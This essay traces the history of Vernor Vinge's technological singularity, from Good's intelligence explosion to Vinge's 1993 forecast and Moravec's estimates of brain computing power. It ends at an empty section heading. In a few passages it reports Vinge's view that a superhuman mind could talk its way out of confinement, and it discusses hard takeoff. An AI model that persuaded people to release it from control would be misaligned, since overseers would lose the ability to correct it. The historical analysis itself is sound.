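# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the expectation that computing power would lead to superintelligence

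## What is the technological singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when a greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving technological progress and the models people use to think about the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction novelist, named the idea in the early 1980s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought the greater intelligence could come from a computer program, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain.

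Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" for what would bring about the singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in the late 1990s as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The singularity is what Vinge thought would happen to history once such an intellect existed.

Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. He published his first story in 1965. Three of his novels won the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction: *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), its prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and *Rainbows End* (2006), about San Diego in the near future. The obituary in the trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credits him with introducing the singularity concept. He did introduce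 the name, but parts of the concept are older, and Vinge himself searched for the people who first thought of them.

### Von Neumann's remark

The oldest precursor Vinge discussed at any length is a single sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician whose work shaped the first electronic computers. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long tribute for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) describes a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

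This sentence is Ulam's description of a conversation, though writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam put other remarks by his friend in quotation marks, but not this one. He gave no date for the conversation and did not state which of them chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but the text doesn't show whether either of them meant more by it than a figure of speech.

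There is also no sign that the conversation concerned thinking machines. In the sentence just before, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that future generations might lose their interest in science. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis in which technological progress had outgrown the world's size and political organization, and he thought the globe dangerously small for the explosive power that people would have by 1980. These are worries about what humans do with powerful tools. Vinge likewise concluded in 1993 that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" but still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

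### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines would overtake their makers has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins this part of the history with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing said little about how this would happen. The British statistician I. J. Good worked out a mechanism in several papers between 1959 and 1965.

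Good (1962) gave an early version of the idea. He reasoned that evolution spent only its last million years or so on the human form, so perhaps most of the difficulty of building a mind lies in reaching the level of a small lizard. He thought that anyone who could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and that one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that point Good expected an explosive development in science. His argument assumes that intelligence depends largely on how much machinery one can afford, and forecasts based on computing power relied on the same assumption thirty years later.

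The famous version of the idea appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. People would have designed the first one, so it could improve on its own design. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

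The argument's first step is strong. A machine that is better at design than its designers can improve on their design, almost by definition. The later steps need more support, because the definition doesn't determine how large each further improvement will be. If each round of redesign is harder than the last, the gains may shrink until the process stalls. Good also didn't specify what the machines would improve. A later analysis, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes three cases. In the first, better software alone sustains the process. The second also requires better chip technology, and the third requires faster chip production as well. The cases differ in speed, since developing new software takes far less time than building a chip factory.

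Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would have designed them. Vinge admired the argument but thought Good had not taken it far enough. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

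### Vinge's stories and the 1983 column

Vinge came to the subject through fiction. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in March 1966, is a chimpanzee, the first subject of an experiment that raises him to human intelligence by connecting his brain to a computer. The story is about what Vinge later called intelligence amplification, which means making existing minds smarter rather than building new ones. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest story he knew about amplifying intelligence through a link between brain and computer. Vinge's choice of hero points to a difficulty that occupied him for decades, which is that a human author can write a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence much more easily than a human raised by the same amount.

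Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) made his reputation. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world, an early version of what people soon called cyberspace, and one of them seeks absolute power over the real world. In 1993, Vinge cited the novella when he noted that a mind equal to a human's could in principle run on a computer much weaker than a brain, if its builders accepted that it would think very slowly. He called this possibility far-fetched, but it distinguishes a mind's speed from its quality, and estimates of how much computing power a mind needs have to account for both.

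Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, he told *Locus* in a 2001 interview. It first appeared in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words that he wrote for the popular science magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, which collects dated quotations and invites readers to find older ones, has no earlier quotation that uses the word in this sense.

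In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". His evidence was that he and other science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, because superhuman minds would arrive long before starships did. A writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. This is weak evidence about the future, since it shows only what some well-informed writers expected, but it does explain why the idea took hold among novelists before it interested many engineers.

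Vinge avoided this obstacle in his own novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip forward through time inside stasis fields and emerge on Earth long after the rest of humanity has left. They have missed the singularity, so Vinge never has to describe it. In a short afterword, he wrote that he thought it very unlikely the whole human race would vanish so cleanly. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he changed the laws of physics. Intelligence cannot exist at the galaxy's core, Earth lies in a region that permits only limited artificial intelligence, and godlike minds live at the edge. This leaves room in the middle for characters a reader can follow.

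### What Vinge added

By 1965, Ulam had reported a conversation about accelerating technology and a break in human affairs, and Good had described machines that design better machines. Vinge combined the two ideas by making smarter-than-human intelligence the cause of the break. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote in 1993. Without it, he thought, accelerating progress would only produce more technical riches than people could properly absorb. In the 2001 interview, he said von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than a human.

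*Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, credits Good with the idea, while *Locus* credits Vinge. Good deserves the credit for the runaway process. The claim that people cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence is much more Vinge's, though Good hinted at it when he declined to guess at the principles of later machines.

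Vinge used the word "singularity" as an analogy and did not mean that something would become infinite, as some readers have thought. In a 2005 talk he explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property breaks down, and nothing there has to be infinite. In physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so that what lies beyond is harder to know. His position seems to have softened with time. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the Internet, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. By 2005 he was calling them "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is much easier to defend. In the same talk he considered past events that might be comparable, including the printing press, agriculture and fire, and judged that the closest was perhaps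 the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

### Three claims under one name

People soon began using the word in ways that didn't fit Vinge's definition. By 1989, a character in a story by Marc Stiegler described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up, and didn't mention superhuman minds. In 2011, a *New Yorker* writer used the word for the moment when artificial intelligence merely matches human intelligence.

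Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to sort out the confusion by distinguishing three schools of thought about the singularity (Yudkowsky, 2007). For each school, he separated a modest "core claim" from a "strong claim" that goes well beyond it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
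|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
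| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | The feedback runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky called the schools "logically distinct", and it is easy to imagine a world in which only one of their claims holds. Suppose that chip makers double the speed of computers every two years until 2100, but nobody ever builds a mind smarter than a person. Change accelerates, human engineers remain in charge of it, and forecasters can predict much of it by extending the trend. Now suppose that technology advances slowly at a constant pace for two centuries, until a laboratory builds one superhuman mind that cannot design a better one. This world has no acceleration or explosion, yet its people cannot foresee what the mind will do. Finally, suppose that progress has been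 flat for decades when a program starts to rewrite itself and far surpasses its makers within a year, while its only known purpose is still to win at chess. This is an explosion without acceleration, and people can predict that the program will win even though they don't know which moves it will make.

Yudkowsky compared the feedback in an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement sets off, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the total keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. A small difference in *k* can therefore determine whether the improvements taper off or run away. Good's argument gives a reason to think that *k* is above zero, but not that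 it is above one.

The core versions of the three claims support each other, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions tend to contradict each other. For example, a person might describe the year 2099 by extending the present growth of computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That person is predicting what the event horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress continues at a human pace, while the explosion view holds that machines would have made it much faster by then.

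Yudkowsky listed Vinge only under the event horizon school, which he regarded as the original meaning of "singularity". But Vinge's 1993 forecast draws on all three schools. He based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware, expected runaway progress once superhuman minds existed, and thought humans could not foresee the result. Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others were right. If computers keep getting faster on schedule, that would support the reasoning behind his dates but would be little evidence for or against the other two claims.

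### The transhumanists and the units they used

The readers who took the idea furthest in the 1990s were transhumanists, who believe that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits in intelligence, health and lifespan. The best-known group, the Extropians, formed in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and held much of their discussion on an email list. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from a two-week argument on that list in September 1998 about whether humans could understand their successors at all. Vinge and a teenage Yudkowsky took part. Even the Extropians did not agree on what "singularity" meant. An old Extropian FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that this was only a definition and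 that nothing followed from it.

Transhumanist writers mostly added calculations to Vinge's forecast, starting from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about once a year, and he expected this to continue for another decade. In 1975, by then at Intel, he lengthened the doubling time to about two years. Strictly, Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. The popular doubling time of eighteen months comes from neither statement and usually refers to chip performance.

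Futurists generally use "Moore's law" more loosely, to mean exponential growth in the computing power that one dollar buys rather than in the number of components on a chip. For a long time the two grew together, since smaller components were also faster and cheaper. They can diverge if a manufacturer packs more components onto a chip and charges proportionally more for it, or if a better circuit design yields more computing from the same number of components. The looser version is the one needed to forecast machine intelligence, because the forecast depends on when somebody can afford a machine of a given power.

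The forecasters measured computing power in operations per second, or ops, where an operation is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. An older unit is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A machine of 100 million MIPS carries out 100 million times one million, or 10<sup>14</sup>, instructions per second, which people usually treat as 10<sup>14</sup> ops. The conversion is rough, since one computer's instruction may do more work than another's, but the estimates of the brain's power that people compare with these figures are much rougher.

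The remaining quantity is the doubling time, the number of years *d* that computing power takes to double. Over *t* years, power grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup>, so long forecasts are very sensitive to *d*. Over the thirty years that Vinge allowed in 1993, a doubling time of two years gives a factor of about 33,000, eighteen months gives about a million, and one year gives about a billion.

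## What did Vinge argue in 1993?

Vinge presented his essay at VISION-21, a symposium held on March 30–31, 1993, and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He cited thirty sources, nine of them works of fiction, including two of his own stories. He cited one book for the hardware trend behind his dates, *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The essay does not include a chart of computer speeds, a growth rate or his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

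Vinge wrote that three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, all but the biological one, depend "in large part" on better hardware. He also based his dates "largely" on the hardware trend. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, drops both qualifiers, which makes its forecast depend more on hardware than the symposium version's did. In a 2003 note included in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

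### Thirty years, or 2005 to 2030?

The essay's abstract opens with its best-known sentence: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge therefore expected the means to exist by 2023, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. In the body of the essay, he made the stronger prediction that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years.

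He then corrected himself in a parenthesis. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed forever, so Vinge gave a fixed range, 2005 to 2030, which ends seven years later than the abstract implies. This is the fairest version to hold him to because it has a closing date. He gave no probability, though, and said only that a date outside the range would surprise him, which could mean anything from mild doubt to near certainty. In his 2003 notes he still thought the range reasonable.

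### The argument in six steps

Vinge never set his argument out as a list, but it needs six claims:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving at about the pace of recent decades.
2. Once the hardware is powerful enough, people will find a way to get human-level intelligence from it.
3. Minds smarter than humans will follow soon afterwards.
4. Those minds will make progress much faster, and part of that progress will be still smarter minds.
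5. Human models of the future will then stop working.
6. Competition will drive people to take these steps, so the singularity will happen if it can.

Vinge's only evidence that hardware would keep improving was its past record, which he called "amazingly steady". He did not explain why the trend should hold for another three decades. Five years later, he had to defend his reliance on it in a debate about the essay organized by the economist Robin Hanson. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that Hanson invited 34 people to comment, among them Good, Moravec and Bostrom. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen, Alexander Chislenko, remarked that people naturally pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak. Vinge agreed, but replied that he had an objective reason to single out hardware, because powerful computing is plausibly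 connected to superhuman intelligence.

Vinge was more careful about the link between computing power and superintelligence than his abstract suggests. He thought AI would almost certainly need brain-level hardware, but never claimed that such hardware would be enough. Until it existed, he thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine to equal a human. He expected developing the software to be a tricky process with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how much more powerful, or why the false starts should end in success.

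This caution does not fit well with his dates. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as his window for superhuman intelligence. If thinking machines need hardware well beyond the brain's, they should come later. If computing power doubles every two years, for example, a machine ten times as powerful as a brain arrives between six and seven years after one that equals it. Vinge's window leaves little room for this delay unless computers match the brain early or one of the other routes produces superhuman intelligence first.

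Vinge also counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but routes that need the same hardware can fail together. As an illustration, suppose each of the four routes has a 30 percent chance of succeeding by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent. Now suppose all four need hardware growth to continue, which has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that if it does, each route independently has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4<sup>4</sup>), or 49 percent. Adding more routes that depend on hardware growth could not raise that chance above 50 percent.

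Vinge's essay devotes one sentence to the step from human-level to superhuman minds. If people can create human equivalence in a machine, he wrote, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly thereafter. The philosopher Max More disputed this in 1998, arguing that human-level AI was fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he talked to found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. This reply described other people's opinions and did not resolve More's doubt.

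Vinge argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, as human thought had before them. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such tests even faster would bring a change as large as the one that separates people from the lower animals. He added that there "seems no reason" why this progress would not include even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter time scale. The comparison makes a large speed-up plausible but doesn't establish its size, and Hanson questioned whether faster processors would speed up progress at all.

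The claim that human models would fail drew the most criticism in Hanson's debate. Vinge restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for "another few years" and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favored something stronger, but he had come to take seriously a tamer picture in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's and draws on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Such a mind would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and people could imagine it fairly well.

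Vinge's last claim was that nobody could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else develops it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He didn't consider the obvious reply that governments that frightened might agree on limits and enforce them together. By 1998 he was wary of this argument's appeal. Responding to Yudkowsky, who had called the singularity both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims about themselves, whether or not the claims were true.

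### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to exceed a human's. A mind with "weak superhumanity" is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. His example was a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people around it, so it would live through about 2,700 years for every day that passes outside. He suspected it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after having tens of thousands of years to think.

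"Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better in kind. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought it would not, although he allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

If a program already thinks as well as a person, a faster computer makes it weakly superhuman with no new idea about minds. If the speedup comes only from chips that double in speed every two years, a program that starts at human speed needs about forty years to become a million times faster. Strong superhumanity requires a better design of mind, the equivalent of rewiring the dog's brain, and more speed does not guarantee that. Vinge's claim that human models would fail depends mostly on strong superhumanity,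 because people could predict a good deal about a very fast engineer. A fast human-level mind might use the extra time to work out how to improve its own design, which a dog could not do, but Vinge did not work through this step.

The distinction also applies to whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a scanned human brain as software. In a post that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) collected, Vinge liked this route because it sidesteps most arguments that machine minds are impossible. But he thought its most conservative form gave only weak superhumanity, in which the uploaded people would think faster without becoming much greater "within themselves".

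Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than human speech and writing allow, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. The size of a self could then grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Someone in Hanson's debate suggested that a person who was enhanced along the way would see no singularity, only a horizon that kept receding. Vinge accepted this but still preferred "singularity", because the change might be too great for the same person to survive it. He wrote that a child could be described as an enhanced embryo, but that "horizon" hardly seemed adequate for what happens in between.

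### Making people smarter instead

Much of the essay is about intelligence amplification, which Vinge thought was very likely a much easier way to achieve superhumanity than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one should be easier than understanding it and then building a machine that does the same. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Amplification also requires less powerful hardware than AI, because the computer adds to a working human brain and doesn't have to equal one.

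He proposed research that ordinary computer science departments could do. Chess tournaments could admit teams of humans and computers, artists could work with programs as partners, and better office networks could make a group more effective than its members. He was most impressed by the Internet. Progress there was fastest, he wrote, and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He believed computer systems would already be collapsing under their own complexity if administrators could not consult each other on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

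Vinge saw direct connections to the brain as a longer-term project. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might provide around a million bits per second, but it would require knowing in detail how vision works and precisely placing an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a connection that fast without giving up an existing sense would be harder still. He suggested that the connection might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

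Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers warned that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge worried that because humans were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, a machine built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

Even so, he returned to amplification as a way to slow things down. In the 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or more. He thought a hard takeoff would be nearly impossible to plan for. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge argued that amplification could help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. It might not delay the transition, but it could give people some thoughtful control over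 it. His friend Mike Gannis objected, on the same evolutionary grounds, that people who make themselves into gods may be more destructive than machines. Vinge accepted the danger and proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

### What he feared

Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, but wrote that it might not be the scariest. He asked his readers to consider how people treat animals. Vinge thought a world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as parts of larger minds. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. They might be the closest thing left to human beings.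 Vinge doubted that people could confine a superhuman mind, because it could talk its way out. He also doubted that they could bind it with strict rules, because competitors would build more capable minds without them.

Vinge drew some of his hope from a principle he remembered Good proposing, though he could not find the source: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He called it wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. He also thought people could influence how the process began, as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts, but he did not know which push would be right.

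Vinge's worst case was an arms race. In 1998, he sketched two countries with military programs for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. As their tools improved, the race would come down to its final hours, and both sides would take very big risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. He also claimed that competition makes the singularity unavoidable, and the same pressure that prevents anyone from stopping discourages them from being careful.

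### How the forecast could fail

Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if the singularity were not coming. In 1993 he thought it might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right about machine minds. In that case, he expected hardware growth to level off in the early 2000s. Engineers need software to design each new generation of chips, which is more complex than the last. Vinge reasoned that if they could not automate enough of that work, they would end up with very powerful machines that they could not improve further, and none would ever "wake up". The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969, a golden age that was also the end of progress.

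Vinge's main argument used the hardware trend as evidence that machine intelligence was coming, but in this scenario the trend itself depends on machines taking over more of the intellectual work of design. A forecaster therefore can't project the hardware trend without also considering software.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle. He proposed a half-serious rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system (*E*) grows only with the logarithm of its hardware power (*H*), so that *E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant. Every doubling of *H* adds the same amount to *E*, so exponential growth in computing power produces only linear improvement in effectiveness. Doubling the effectiveness of a system that runs a million operations per second would require a trillion operations per second. Vinge did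 not claim that the rule was true, and he conceded that he had no way to measure effectiveness.

Taken literally, the rule would delay superhuman software but not rule it out, since linear growth eventually passes any fixed level. Hardware growth must also stop for there to be no singularity. Vinge gave a reason for such a stop in later talks.

He also suggested watching how people programmed, which would be better evidence than disasters in large software projects. Those would be weak evidence, because some would happen in any case. If people kept building software as engineers, specifying exactly what each part should do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began using less predictable methods borrowed from biology on very powerful computers, the singularity was probably on its way. In that case, he thought people might best describe the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen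 years later "in animal (or at least biological) terms". He expected them to trust such systems even with lives, as they had long trusted dogs.

During the debate, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it "really foolish" to bet on them. In the posts that Finney and colleagues collected, he ranked first a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors. Second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gradual merging of humanity and its technology into one compound creature. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how close the first two were, but five years after the essay he considered no singularity more likely than most of the routes to one.

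Hanson gave up trying to pin the idea down. He concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were separate from the concept and undefended. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had given reasons for both in 1993. But the two points Vinge defended in 1998 include neither the hardware trend nor the years 2005 and 2030.

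In his 2003 notes, Vinge added that the 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that even with enough raw computing power, people might be unable to organize the parts into anything superhuman. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computing professionals, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He instead offered them several futures, three of which followed from different paths for hardware. If exponential growth ended in a collapse, perhaps because everything depended on the same vulnerable chips, there would be no more computers. If it leveled off, programmers would maintain old software forever. If it continued for long enough, the singularity would follow.

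### The 2007 talk

Vinge gave his fullest account of how the singularity might fail to happen to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins with software. In this scenario, companies attempt ever larger projects to exploit better hardware, but these fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for faster machines that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow their plans for improvement. Moore's law then ends without reaching a physical limit. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. By 2040, old enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

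This completes Murphy's Counterpoint by explaining why the growth in hardware would end. Observers can also check for this failure. If people keep buying much more computing power because they keep finding profitable uses for it, this particular failure is not happening, though other kinds still could be.

Vinge then sketched three long-term futures for a world without superhuman minds. In "A Return to MADness", countries resume the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and eventually fight. In "The Golden Age", the world is peaceful, population falls, living standards rise everywhere, and people who live long and stay youthful take an interest in the distant future because they expect to see it. In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He considered this future much more plausible than the golden age. To improve humanity's chances, he recommended first cutting the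 cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold, then building self-sufficient settlements in space.

In his notes for the talk, he warned readers who might find them out of context that he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) leaves out "non-catastrophic", which makes the claim stronger than the one in his notes, where he also wrote that many catastrophes were plausible.

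## How much computing power did the forecasters think a mind needs?

Vinge's dates depended on when computers would match the brain, so forecasters needed a figure for the brain's abilities in operations per second. Nobody could measure this directly, so they had to estimate it. Moravec took a small part of the brain whose work computers could already do and scaled up from it to the whole brain. Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their estimates on the number of signals that pass between brain cells. Moravec's result was about a thousand times smaller than Bostrom's.

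### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec had already used this method in *Mind Children*, the book Vinge cited. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked through it again for a transhumanist journal. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robotics researchers had written programs that do similar work. A human retina contains about 100 million neurons, but the optic nerve that carries its output has only about a million fibers. Each fiber carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. The calculation has four steps:

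1. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections for each image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so it needs 100 million instructions for a whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second. A computer therefore needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to keep up with it.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> ops.

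All of these numbers are round, and small changes in them affect the result. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A full square centimeter of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, which would make the brain only 30,000 times larger than the retina. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) notes that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation from the retina in 1989. Merkle got between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> ops, which puts Moravec's figure at the top of Merkle's range.

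Spread over the brain's 100 billion neurons, 10<sup>14</sup> ops gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. At that rate, the 100-MIPS computer in Navlab, an early self-driving van, matched the computing power of a housefly's 100,000 neurons. Moravec admitted that 1,000 instructions per second were probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He meant the figure for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, without imitating each one. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) states the same condition as "100 million MIPS of efficient computation". Programmers had efficient programs for finding edges but not for most of what the rest of the brain does, so Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run programs that nobody had written.

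### Two checks on the figure

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions per second, using 256 special chips. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. This is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

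This check is very weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were worth 10 billion MIPS, the same reasoning would require an efficiency of 1/3,000, which doesn't sound absurd either for an organ that evolved to do other things. The match might rule out estimates below 3 million MIPS, but only if chess at that level requires that much computing. Deep Blue's designers built it to search as many moves as possible, not to play as a person does. 3 million MIPS was enough to win with that method, but a better method might need far less.

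Moravec's other check used memory. He assumed that the brain stores most of its information in its synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each holds about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would then hold 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a machine with the brain's memory would normally run at 100 million MIPS, the same figure the retina method gives. Moravec thought the ratio held because people want computers to respond at a human pace. He noted that it varies with the job, since video processors have much more speed relative to memory and time-lapse security cameras have much less. The agreement between the two methods depends on the guess of one byte per synapse and on the brain having about the same ratio of memory to speed as a desktop computer.

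### Counting signals between neurons

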